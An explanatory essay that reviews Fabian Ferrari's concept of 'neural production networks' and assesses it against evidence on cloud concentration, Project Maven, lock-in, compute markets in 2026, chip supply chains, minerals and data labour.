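# Fabian Ferrari's "neural production networks" and the geography of AI infrastructure

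## What a neural production network is

A neural production network is an arrangement for making things with artificial intelligence in which the work is spread across many places and all of it depends on computing power. The term comes from Fabian Ferrari, an assistant professor in Cultural AI at Utrecht University, who uses it to argue that the few firms that own this computing power gain power over everyone else in the network. Ferrari studied at the London School of Economics and the Oxford Internet Institute, and from 2022 to 2024 did postdoctoral research on AI governance in a project under the media scholar José van Dijck, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' notice *New CDH affiliated member*. The Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. Fabian Ferrari* lists his current research subject as "digital leverage", the power that comes from holding a position in AI production that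 others have to go through.

Ferrari introduced the idea in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Forces of Neural Production* (2022), a few months before the release of ChatGPT. A journal article, "Neural production networks: AI's infrastructural geographies", followed in December 2023 in *Environment and Planning F* (volume 2, issue 4, pages 459–476), according to Utrecht University's listing. This account follows the thesis, which is earlier and, at some 66,000 words, longer. Utrecht also lists papers on AI-generated media (2022, with Fenwick McKelvey) and the roles of states in platform governance (2024), which the thesis's later chapters also cover.

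By 2022 many scholars, including Kate Crawford in *Atlas of AI* (2021), which Ferrari quotes, had said that a few firms controlled the infrastructure of AI. Few had asked how this concentration affected the geography of production, meaning which places do which part of the work and on whose terms. Most critical research had examined the hidden labour behind AI, such as the work of labelling training images, and Ferrari chose to leave that subject largely to others. The thesis opens by comparing Google with the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. Carnegie's steel, coal and coke had to travel by ship and rail, while Google can instantly send a customer a service for finding patterns in satellite images over a cable. The comparison helps to explain why it is not obvious what a map of Google's production should show.

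### Global production networks

Ferrari started from global production network theory, an established theory in economic geography. A global production network consists of the firms, states and other actors in several countries that together make, distribute and consume a good or service. Researchers studying coffee, a typical subject, look at how retailers, roasters and suppliers deal with one another. Usually one company, the lead firm, coordinates the network and has the most power over the rest.

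In a 2008 paper that Ferrari relies on, Neil Coe and colleagues objected to drawing production as a straight line from raw materials to finished goods. They described it as a constantly changing circuit with many links and feedback loops. In the coffee trade, for example, what shops sell affects what roasters order, which in turn affects what farmers plant.

Research in this tradition examines three things, which Ferrari takes from the geographer Marion Werner. One is where people create value and who ends up with it. Value here includes both the surplus that comes from workers' labour and rents, the income a firm earns because it controls something others need, such as an advanced technology, a well-known brand or a favourable trade rule.

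Embeddedness means the ties between a network and particular places and societies. Martin Hess, another geographer, divided it into the sites where the work happens, the institutions and culture around it, and the social ties among the participants. These can be in different countries. Ferrari gives the example of Uber, which could avoid a legal challenge from drivers in South Africa because they had brought it against the wrong firm. The legally responsible one was in the Netherlands.

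Power also takes three forms: the power of firms over other firms, the power of states and international bodies over firms, and the collective power of unions and campaign groups. Christopher Foster and Mark Graham (Graham supervised Ferrari's thesis) had complained that this division left little room for the digital.

Scholars had developed this theory by studying physical goods, which Ferrari thought limited its direct use for AI. This is a fair account of the theory's history, but it is less clear that it shows a defect in the theory. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), which applies the neighbouring theory of global value chains to AI, agrees that past research focused on commodities and supply chains of goods, but finds nothing in the approach that rules out services.

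### From territory to computation

Ferrari defines neural production networks as "geographically dispersed but computationally enveloped production arrangements powered by ...". He adapted the phrase from Werner, who had described global production networks as "transactionally linked but geographically dispersed production arrangements". Both definitions describe production spread across different places, but in Ferrari's, computation rather than buying and selling holds those places together.

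An artificial neural network is a computing system made of layers of simple connected units. It learns from data how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "lorry". Ferrari bases the definition of a neural production network on this technique because "artificial intelligence" is too vague to study. Researchers in many fields took up the technique after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the annual contest based on ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures, by 10.8 percentage points. About 49,000 people in 167 countries had labelled ImageNet's 3.2 million images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

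Computational envelopment is the dependence of production on computing resources, together with the power this dependence gives to whoever owns them. Ferrari reasons that a neural network is a computing system, so no neural production network can exist without computation, whereas a global production network could, at least in theory. He contrasts envelopment with territorial expansion, the spread of production over more of the globe, in terms of industry concentration, regulation and culture.

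A researcher who studies industry concentration in terms of territory will ask how lead firms exploit differences between places, for example by outsourcing work to where wages are low to cut costs, whereas one who thinks in terms of envelopment will ask who owns the computers that neural networks run on and how other firms come to need them. Location still matters somewhat, since data centres have to go somewhere, but Ferrari judges the new networks "far less spatially rooted" than those for physical goods. That judgement is in tension with another point in the same chapter, that data centres go where land and cooling water are plentiful, taxes are low and energy is cheap.

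Global production networks have been hard to regulate because laws are national or local, while production crosses borders. Some governments responded with disclosure and due diligence laws on the social and environmental effects of production. These laws may apply to a domestic lead firm even when the production happens abroad. Ferrari notes that the idea of global value chains influenced many of them, and argues that one needs a theory of such networks to understand the harm they do and to judge whether proposed rules would reduce it. Ferrari hopes the thesis will have a similar practical use. If power comes from owning computing, regulators need instruments aimed at dominance itself, and Ferrari's example is the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

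Culture is the loosest of the three comparisons. Critics of global production have long written about commodity fetishism, Marx's term for the mistake of seeing value as a natural property of a thing and forgetting the labour that went into it. Distance between factory and shop makes the mistake easier. Ferrari argues that some industries hardly have commodities any more, because firms rent out access to a service instead of selling an object. The video game *Fortnite*, for example, is free to play and earns money from character outfits that the company can copy endlessly. This is a real change in how firms earn money, but *Fortnite* shows that it can happen without neural networks, so the change is weak evidence for a distinction based on them.

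Ferrari uses the new term to keep the strengths of the older theory while accounting for what is particular to AI. Ferrari does not say that neural production networks replace global ones, or that a given network must be one or the other. The comparison is therefore best read as two sets of questions that a researcher can ask about the same network, and the thesis's main example shows why both are useful.

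### Project Maven

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that began by using machine learning to sort through drone video and satellite images. Google started work on it in late 2017. Ferrari draws its production as a circuit in which images pass from the Pentagon to Google's data centres, then to an outsourcing company and its annotators, and back again.

The Intercept (2019) describes the steps, based on leaked emails. In October 2017 Google sent raw images, with instructions for labelling them, to a company called CrowdFlower, later Figure Eight. CrowdFlower ran a website where people signed up for very small paid tasks. These workers marked the buildings, trees and other objects in the images so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. Over the next month Google's project began to show results as engineers improved the guidelines for the workers. This is the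 kind of feedback loop Coe and colleagues had in mind.

The older theory's concepts of value, embeddedness and power already explain much of this. On value, websites of this type paid as little as $1 an hour, while Google projected in internal documents that the contract would grow to $250 million. On embeddedness, Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, though it is unknown which of them handled the Maven images. An account executive at the company confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. Power is clearest in the protest that followed. Some 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the project, several resigned, and in June 2018 Google said that it would let the contract lapse the following March. The annotators had no comparable means of objecting because nobody had told them whom the work was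 for.

Envelopment adds an explanation of why the Pentagon was a customer in this circuit at all. In most production networks, such an enormously rich buyer would direct its suppliers. Ferrari argues that the Pentagon could not develop deep learning for satellite images on its own, and that Google and its peers have centralised the means of producing AI so far that "even the Pentagon cannot avoid relying on their services". The older theory also allows for powerful suppliers, but under Ferrari's version a researcher would look for them first among the owners of computers.

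However, Ferrari's account of the example does not separate Google's compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, from the engineers and software Google also supplied. Later events partly separated them. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published part of an email in which a Google vice-president, Kent Walker, told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work. That company would use Google's cloud for some of it, but only as a "basic compute service", without Google's AI tools. So the Pentagon could replace Google's engineers and image-recognition software while still using Google's computers for some of the work. This supports Ferrari on the importance of compute. It is much weaker evidence of dependence on Google, because basic compute is the part of a cloud company's offer that a customer can most easily buy from a competitor.

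By September 2026 the programme's main product was the Maven Smart System, from the data-analysis company Palantir. Reporting from a conference of defence officials, Harper (2026) writes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. One of the officials, James Mazol, called compute one of the department's biggest challenges. He explained that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that it was asking Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Eight years after the Google protest, the military was still short of compute, partly because of its own secrecy rules.

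### What the definition leaves to be proved

The Maven example shows a gap in the reasoning. Every neural network needs computation, including a small one that a student trains on a laptop. Under the definition, that student's work is computationally enveloped, yet it doesn't depend on any cloud company. A steel mill needs power too, but that alone doesn't make it dependent on one electricity company. That depends on how many companies sell power nearby, whether the mill could generate its own, and what switching would cost.

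The same goes for AI. To conclude that a particular firm has power over production because that production needs computation, one has to show that few firms own computing resources on the necessary scale and that their customers would find it hard to leave or build their own. Both claims depend on the market at the time, and may hold in one year but not another, or for training the largest models but not for running small ones. The definition doesn't establish either claim, so a reader who takes "enveloped" to mean "controlled by Amazon, Google or Microsoft" is assuming what has to be shown.

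This also affects whether the new term is necessary. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* keeps the older vocabulary and allows that infrastructure suppliers may be highly concentrated and have power over the rest of the chain. Zook and Grote (2025), in *Global digital networks*, adapt the theory of global production networks differently, around people, things and places. Either approach can accommodate a dominant cloud company. Ferrari's approach has the advantage of making compute hard to overlook, but it makes dependence sound like a matter of definition.

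Other sources provide some of the missing evidence. An analysis published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes an AI cloud market in which the largest providers benefit from their scale and from the way their services fit together, while smaller specialist clouds also sell AI compute. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The political geography of AI infrastructure*, a project that ran from April 2023 to March 2024, started from the observation that researchers in most countries have to send their data abroad to train an advanced model. It set out to establish which companies own the largest cloud facilities and where these are, so Ferrari's former institute still saw a need to map ownership a year after his thesis. The thesis bases its claim of concentration on a study of three companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

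## How Amazon, Google and Microsoft gain control

Ferrari studied how the three companies act as lead firms, and whether lead firms in other industries act the same way. He used the companies' web pages and technical papers, policy reports, and news stories, some of which drew on leaked emails.

Research on global production networks usually describes two kinds of lead firm. A clothing brand such as Nike handles design and marketing, while contractors in low-wage countries make the clothes. A carmaker such as Toyota runs factories and controls its suppliers and dealers. Ferrari argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead gain power by renting out computing that other firms need.

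Ferrari chose Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their share of the market in cloud infrastructure, meaning computing, storage and networking that a provider owns and rents to customers over the internet. According to the research firm Gartner, Amazon had 40.8% of this market in 2020, Microsoft 19.7%, Alibaba 9.5% and Google 6.1%. Apple was worth more than any of the three Ferrari chose, but it rented no general infrastructure to others, and its iCloud service ran on Amazon's and Microsoft's computers. Alibaba had a larger share than Google, but Ferrari left out both Alibaba and Huawei because there were few sources in English on how the Chinese companies worked.

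All three firms were already dominant, so the cases alone can't show whether the practices they share explain their dominance or are common to any cloud company. A comparison with IBM, which also sells cloud AI services but has a tiny share of the market, would help to distinguish these explanations. The market share figures also include website hosting and ordinary storage, as Ferrari acknowledges, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the computing used for AI.

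### Subsidies and rents

Cross-subsidisation means using profits or resources from one part of a firm to support another. Ferrari's main example is DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind made an operating loss of £477 million in 2019, and that year Google waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that the laboratory owed. Ferrari is more interested in a subsidy that does not appear in the accounts, which is DeepMind's use of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) to train its systems. Google designed these chips for neural networks and also rents them to outsiders.

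To give an idea of what this was worth, he cites a journalist's estimate for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. At Google's list price of $32 an hour each, 128 TPUs running around the clock would cost $688,128 a week, for an undisclosed number of weeks.

The real subsidy is unknown, because Google has not published what it charges DeepMind. The chip count is also doubtful, because DeepMind's 2020 announcement described 128 processor cores on about 16 TPUs. At the same price, 16 TPUs would cost $86,016 a week. With either count, a few weeks of training would account for a small part of a £477 million loss, though these estimates leave out the experiments before the final run.

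The money for such subsidies comes partly from rentier relations, the arrangements through which a firm collects rents. Amazon designed a chip called Inferentia, which lowers its own costs for the voice assistant Alexa and brings in rent from customers, who pay between $0.228 and $4.721 an hour to use it. Amazon's cloud division made 63.3% of the company's operating income in 2019, according to an investigation by Democrats in the US House of Representatives that Ferrari cites.

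Google's accounts fit the argument less well. In 2021 its cloud division brought in 7.5% of revenue and was still losing money, while advertising brought in 81.3%. So during the years Ferrari studied, advertisers rather than cloud customers paid for DeepMind. Cloud revenue could cover more of the cost now. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts it at $30.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, twice what it was a year earlier.

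Ferrari also claims that cloud companies create, increase and capture value all at once, whereas a carmaker has to create value before it can increase and capture it. He contrasts this with the "linear" value creation of global production networks, which seems unfair to a theory whose supporters had rejected linearity in 2008. He replies in a footnote that the contrast is with physical commodities, not the theory. That is reasonable, but he still attributes linear value creation to global production networks in the chapter's summary table and conclusion. The contrast with physical goods is also weaker than it looks, since Google has to build a data centre before anyone can rent it.

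### How hard it is to leave

Lock-in is the set of technical and financial obstacles that keep a customer from changing provider. Ferrari explains it with an imaginary marketing agency that wants to use its social media data to plan future campaigns but employs no machine learning experts. The agency uses SageMaker Autopilot, an Amazon service that builds models automatically. The agency supplies its data, the service tries many combinations of model and settings, and the agency picks one from a ranked list.

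Amazon's model-building tool works only with Amazon's own products for storing the data and running the finished model. According to Ferrari, the agency could not combine the tool with storage from Google or Microsoft. Choosing the tool therefore committed the agency to two more Amazon products, and it would have to replace all three to leave.

An internal Google document, published by the House investigation, shows that the company's pricing staff discussed using BigQuery, a data storage service, as an entry point and then offering a discount on the related analysis services. A customer who used them all would find it "much harder" to "migrate away from us". This is the chapter's best evidence of intent, but it only records a question staff were considering. It doesn't show how many customers later tried to leave and failed.

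An agency with files in Google's storage could still copy them to Amazon's, so "could not combine" means that combining the two took extra work and money. How strict the lock-in was also depended on the product. Amazon's engineers described Autopilot as a "white box", a tool that lets customers see how it builds a model. With Google's equivalent, customers could not see the model and could only send it new data and receive predictions. A customer who left Google would therefore have had to start again, while one who left Amazon would have known what to rebuild.

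Customers now have more ways to avoid being locked in to one provider. CoreWeave, Lambda and Vultr, smaller clouds that rent out AI chips, charge nothing for moving data elsewhere, according to CBINEWS's *Gartner发布2026云AI基础设施魔力象限* (2026), a Chinese summary of Gartner's review of 17 AI cloud providers. That they advertise this suggests some other providers still charge exit fees. The same review warns that Huawei's customers may find it costly to leave because the company uses its own chips and software. Huawei, one of the firms missing from the thesis, therefore seems to keep customers in the same way.

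### Free software and paid chips

The third mechanism explains why companies that profit from controlling AI infrastructure also give AI tools away. Google, for example, published the code for TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, in November 2015. Ferrari dates the release to February 2017, but that is when version 1.0 came out.

Developers can download TensorFlow for free. It runs easily on TPUs, so renting these from Google is a convenient next step for a developer whose model outgrows the office computer. Outsiders find and fix faults in the software, and students who learn it at university arrive at Google already trained. Ferrari calls this decentralising the production of AI while centralising its provision. Almost anyone can build a model with these tools, but very few firms could compete with the companies that supply them.

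Free tools also help with public relations. When journalists revealed Google's part in Project Maven, the company described its work as providing open-source TensorFlow software, though internally it was counting on a large contract. Ferrari found a similar inconsistency at Amazon. One of its policy directors told the House of Lords there was a difference between "dominance and prevalence". Nine months later, after Amazon had lost a Pentagon contract to Microsoft, a spokesperson called it "the clear leader in cloud computing".

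The chapter's counterexample is FakeApp, a program built with TensorFlow that people used in 2018 to put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Ferrari takes this as proof that Google did not fully control what people did with its software. FakeApp also shows that free software need not lead to paid chips, because it ran on a home computer with a good graphics card. Many researchers later moved to PyTorch, a free rival from Facebook, so Google did not keep the developers it had trained either.

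Christopher Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* offers a broader explanation. Foster uses the term "strategic market openness" for giving away valuable parts of AI to serve the firm's wider goals. Google's goal with TensorFlow was to bring customers to its chips, which agrees with the thesis. Meta had no cloud business, but it has published the weights of its Llama models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that if other companies built on Meta's technology, it could become the industry standard, and Meta could then add their improvements to its own products more easily.

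Foster also sorts relationships between AI firms and their customers by how much control the supplier keeps. At one end, a customer buys a finished product under contract. Others rent a model through an online interface and never see how it works. Amazon lets customers switch between models from competing developers but keeps control of the computers that run them. A company that downloads a model from Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek can run it anywhere, within the terms of a licence. Projects such as BLOOM, a multilingual model from an academic collaboration, are at the other end and come close to full open source.

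The Amazon case supports Ferrari, since the power there comes from the computers rather than the model. But Foster gives more weight to what customers gain. Even a firm that depends on someone else's computers can learn from an open model, adapt it and build its own skills. The thesis mostly treats free tools as bait. Foster's categories come from existing studies and have not yet been tested on particular industries, so it is unclear how often customers gain in this way.

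### From cloud tools to foundation models

The thesis came out just before foundation models became a mass-market product. These are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and Ferrari had already noticed the arrangement behind the best-known of them. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and it then built the company a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on this machine, and Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the project to Formula 1, where carmakers develop technology that later reaches family cars. Microsoft similarly meant to rent the same kind of infrastructure to everyone else.

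In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) use the term "Big AI" for AI's dependence on the infrastructure, resources and investments of large technology companies. They traced the companies' partnerships and investments and found that Microsoft had put about $11 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Other laboratories were less tied to one company. Google was a preferred cloud provider for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Amazon sold access to those models.

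They then collected the web pages of all 852 cloud products that the three companies offered and mapped which products mentioned which others. Many products without "AI" in their names still mentioned it. Almost half of Google's products mentioned AI or machine learning, as did 36.8% of Microsoft's, but only 9% of Amazon's. Amazon was nevertheless the largest provider, so its lead probably owed little to AI at that point. The map is good evidence for integration because it shows how the companies want their products to fit together, but it can't show how customers combine those products or whether customers feel trapped.

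### Who controls compute in 2026

Market shares are an obvious test of Ferrari's claim that a few firms would keep control. The table gives two measures, in per cent. The 2020 and 2024 figures, from Gartner (2025) and its earlier edition, cover infrastructure alone. The figures for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, from Synergy Research Group, also include ready-made platforms for building software, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

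| | 2020 | 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 40.8 | 37.7 | 29 | 26 |
| Microsoft | 19.7 | 23.9 | 20 | 19 |
| Google | 6.1 | 9.0 | 13 | 16 |
| The three together | 66.6 | 70.6 | 63 | 61 |
| Alibaba | 9.5 | 7.2 | 4 | 4 |

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that Amazon, Google and Microsoft's combined share of the cloud market rose slowly, from 61% in late 2023 to 63% two years later. Their share has now slipped back, but the market grew so fast that their quarterly cloud revenue still rose from about $71 billion to $110 billion in a year, according to figures Haranas reports. By this measure, the thesis has held up well.

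The newcomers in Haranas's ranking are SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026 and has 3% of the market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave, with 2% each. Anthropic rents much of its computing from others, so part of what its customers pay goes to other cloud companies. Its 2% share is therefore weak evidence that it is independent of them.

The AI laboratories have also spread their purchases across more suppliers. Microsoft's exclusive position at OpenAI ended in January 2025, and that November OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts OpenAI's total commitments at $750 billion. Anthropic made $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, with suppliers including SpaceX and Google, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

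Some of Anthropic's suppliers are new or little known. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with a London company for capacity in West Virginia. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another six-year contract, with Volta. The Volta deal shows that new companies can still enter the market, although both contracts are promises to buy and much of the capacity may not exist yet.

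But few customers can buy on this scale. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A buyer of that size can persuade a supplier to build a data centre for it. The marketing agency has to take the products and prices on offer, so it may be locked in while the laboratories become freer.

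Many of the alternative suppliers also depend on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models but which the thesis does not treat as a lead firm. According to CBINEWS's summary of its review, Gartner warns that CoreWeave relies too heavily on Nvidia for both chips and financial support, and adds that Lambda gets the newest chips through an investment partnership with Nvidia. A laboratory that leaves Microsoft for one of these clouds therefore still depends on Nvidia.

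Ferrari missed this because he defined lead firms by their dominance in renting out infrastructure, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. His argument that scarce, specialised chips were a source of rent still helps to explain Nvidia's position. Google now depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do because it has its own chips, called TPUs, while Microsoft's chips still play a limited part in training large models. Laboratories are also looking for alternatives to Nvidia. Anthropic plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of chips from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

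None of the three companies owns the largest single site either. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. It was built by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. One site is little evidence of total capacity, but Colossus 2 shows that a newcomer with enough money could build on this scale within a few years.

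Models that companies can download pose a different challenge. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted such models from China, The Record reported in November 2026, citing the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. A company that uses one still needs computers but can choose whose to use, which weakens the link between a cloud provider's models and its computers. However, the chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. That would be a form of lock-in outside Ferrari's three mechanisms, because the Chinese developers do not own the computers and, in most cases, collect no rent from the companies that downloaded their models.

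## Where AI is made, and what the framework leaves out

The marketing agency and the AI laboratories all rent computers, but Ferrari gives only scattered information about where those computers are. The thesis offers a theory of dependence supported by case studies rather than an inventory of the places where AI is made.

Ferrari writes that the subject lacks theory, not data, and he chose cases that he thought would reveal how the industry works rather than cases that would cover it. He warns that companies' published documents leave out details the companies want to keep from competitors and regulators. If a company hides the size of a site or the name of a supplier, his method can't recover it. He mentions fieldwork in data centres as another way to do the study. In a footnote, he acknowledges that one could argue for "an" instead of "the" in the subtitle, *The Infrastructural Geography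 of Artificial Intelligence*.

Ferrari's framework can be useful without mapping where AI is made. But he also claims that AI's production networks are much less tied to particular places than those for physical goods, and whether he is right depends a great deal on which inputs one counts.

### Data centres

The thesis gives the most detail about Amazon. In 2022 the company grouped its data centres into 84 availability zones in 26 regions. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply, and a region is a cluster of zones. Amazon planned eight more regions, in countries from Canada to New Zealand, and all eight had opened by the end of 2025, when it listed 38 regions and 120 zones. Ferrari uses the 2022 figures to warn against picturing Amazon's network only as flows of data and money, because its services also have to run in particular places with their own laws.

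These figures give little information about AI, because a zone counts once whether it holds a hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand. Counting data centres is misleading for the same reason. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, cites one such count, in which the United States has the most, followed by Germany, the United Kingdom, China, Canada and France.

Ranking countries by computing performance gives a very different order. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers and places about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves about 10% for all other countries, including Germany. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total and ends in March 2025, before much new construction.

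Ferrari uses a tax case to show how firms use differences between places. In 2017 the European Commission ordered Amazon to pay about €250 million in back taxes to Luxembourg, arguing that the country had given the company illegal state aid. The EU's General Court annulled the order in May 2021, and the thesis covers the case only up to that point. The Commission appealed to the European Court of Justice and lost the appeal in December 2023.

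To explain how the arrangement worked, Ferrari cites research by Phillips and colleagues, who found that Amazon's Luxembourg companies accounted for about 75% of its international sales. Amazon also accumulated losses from subsidiaries elsewhere, which it could turn into tax credits.

This is a weak example for a theory of AI because the dispute was about Amazon's European retail business between 2006 and 2014, and the arrangement didn't require a data centre in Luxembourg. Ferrari anticipates the objection that all multinational companies operate across legal systems. He replies that oil companies do so too, but that they extract a scarce natural resource, whereas the designs of neural networks are hidden from view. That difference, even if real, has no bearing on tax. The case is more useful for showing that a firm can book its income far from its machines, so a map of who profits from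 AI would look different from a map of data centres.

### Chips and minerals

Ferrari treats chips as something cloud companies own and rent out, and he says little about who makes them or where. He leaves out minerals deliberately. He writes that choosing to study one part of AI's infrastructure also means choosing not to study another, and he gives the mining and processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, as an example of what he excludes.

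Ana Valdivia, a researcher at Oxford, took up these subjects in a 2024 study of minerals, data centres, model development and electronic waste. In Tubaro's summary, Valdivia describes a production process divided among formally independent firms, which unequal power subjects to the same discipline. The communities that suffer the damage do not necessarily benefit from the finished product.

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) follows one product, ChatGPT, through four stages: infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste. Infrastructure includes minerals, chips, software and data centres. The paper describes these stages as a repeating process because companies have to keep replacing their hardware.

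Their account of chips shows how few places can do some of the work. Nvidia, whose chips power ChatGPT, reported obtaining tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies around the world, but the next stages depend on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of AI chips. It relies on machines that print extremely fine patterns onto silicon, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Chip production can move, but at enormous expense. For some time TSMC produced the most advanced chips only in Taiwan, but it has since built plants in Arizona at a cost of about $40 billion, with the promise of a large American subsidy.

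This is a problem for the claim that AI is only loosely tied to places. Ferrari accepts in a footnote that neural production networks include the servers and other devices in data centres, so it is hard to see why they should not also include the factories that make the chips for those devices. The networks seem loosely tied to places partly because he leaves out some of their least movable parts.

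The evidence on minerals is less decisive. Tubaro uses the term "dual footprint" for AI's combined effects on the natural and social environments that supply its resources. Her article compares two cases using published research and official statistics, with no new fieldwork. In the first, Argentina supplies lithium and data work to the United States. In the second, Madagascar supplies nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and data work to France.

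Mining brings serious problems as well as gains to Argentina and Madagascar. Argentina had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022. In Madagascar, mining made up 32.2% of exports in 2021 but provided only 1.07% of government revenue.

None of these figures is for AI alone. Lithium batteries also go into cars and phones, and Muldoon and colleagues note that chips for training AI made up less than 1% of high-end chips. Tubaro cites an estimate by Berthelot and colleagues that running one generative AI service for a year takes as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of that was for web servers and users' own devices, many of which people would have bought anyway. AI needs mines, but it probably used only a small part of their output when these researchers made their estimates. The building boom since then may have raised its share.

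### Data and labour

Ferrari sometimes mentions where training data comes from. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, learned from 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that exists mostly thanks to publicly funded research. But his framework does not treat data as a separate element. In a footnote to the final chapter, he explains that he prioritized computing and that one could make a compelling case for data instead. His example is DALL-E mini, an image generator that independent developers trained on about 15 million labelled images. He leaves the geography of such datasets to future research.

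Ferrari originally planned to make labour the main subject. He intended to spend several months in Bangalore, India, from late April 2020, studying companies that label data for AI. He wanted to observe the workplaces, interview people and compare what he found with how the companies and their clients described the work. Many people expected technical progress to make such work obsolete, but he suspected the opposite. He had a visa, funding, accommodation and a place at a local university when the pandemic forced him to cancel.

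He then rebuilt the project around documents. He also decided against formal video interviews because he doubted that he could win enough trust that way. The change widened the thesis, as he says, by leading to the chapters on European regulation and AI-generated media. But it also removed the part of the research that would have taken him to a place where people make AI. In the conclusion, he still acknowledges that AI needs people to label data, repair hardware and run data centres.

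Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, did the kind of fieldwork that Ferrari had to give up, in different countries. They started in France in 2018, with 908 questionnaires and 92 interviews. They noticed that French technology companies also looked for workers in poorer French-speaking countries, so they went to Madagascar, where they collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people and observed four companies. Another 2,428 questionnaires came from workers in Spain and Latin America, with Venezuela as the main case.

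The researchers distinguish three kinds of work. People prepare training data, for example by recording their voices or labelling pictures. They verify a system's output, for example by checking whether a voice assistant understood a request. They sometimes do the job that customers believe the AI is doing, which the researchers call impersonation.

The most striking case of impersonation involved "smart" cameras in French shops that were supposed to flag suspected shoplifting automatically. In fact, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, were watching the footage and raising the alarm.

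Local conditions strongly influenced how people worked. In France most of them worked alone at home through online platforms, and over two thirds had another job. In Madagascar home internet was too expensive for many people, so small companies employed them in offices. Those companies could draw on an existing call-centre industry and French-speaking workers. In Venezuela the currency had collapsed, and educated people took some of the worst-paid tasks because these paid in dollars. They might earn $0.50 to $1.50 for solving a thousand of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

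Clients also tended to use open platforms for simple preparation work, where volume and variety counted most, but preferred companies with managers and regular staff for confidential work. The workers' main problem was that they had no claim on the money the AI companies made, and an employment contract didn't change that. In Madagascar the contracts were often short, payments arrived late and wages rose more slowly than prices.

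Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that they used different methods in different countries, so they can't strictly compare the countries. Their fieldwork ended in 2022, before most of the testing and correcting of chatbots took place. Even so, it is strong evidence that wages, language and infrastructure affect who does the work and on what terms.

Tubaro argues in an article on the dual footprint that local employers and families are, in effect, subsidising AI companies abroad. Many Argentine data workers have a main job that provides the social protection their platform does not. In Madagascar, nine out of ten data workers are under 35, and many still live with their parents because the pay is so low. Tubaro doesn't put a figure on this subsidy. Ferrari's account of cross-subsidisation would leave it out, because that account covers the movement of money and computing inside a company.

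Clients can move data work between countries much more easily than a chip factory, but the workers still depend on the infrastructure where they live. When one platform decided that Venezuelan work was unsatisfactory, it limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects. Workers told the researchers about power cuts, slow internet and old computers, which probably explain much of the poor quality. The platform could turn to people elsewhere, while the Venezuelans still had to rely on their country's electricity supply.

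### How far AI depends on place

Ferrari compares AI with physical goods in general, but these vary widely in how easily their production can move. Coffee needs a particular climate, whereas a clothing brand can switch to a factory in a cheaper country fairly quickly. A large data centre is more like a coffee farm, because it depends on local conditions, above all a large supply of electricity, and stays where it is once built.

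Electricity demand has become a serious constraint. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projects that this will double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the agency sees growth limited by delays in connecting new sites to the grid and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part).

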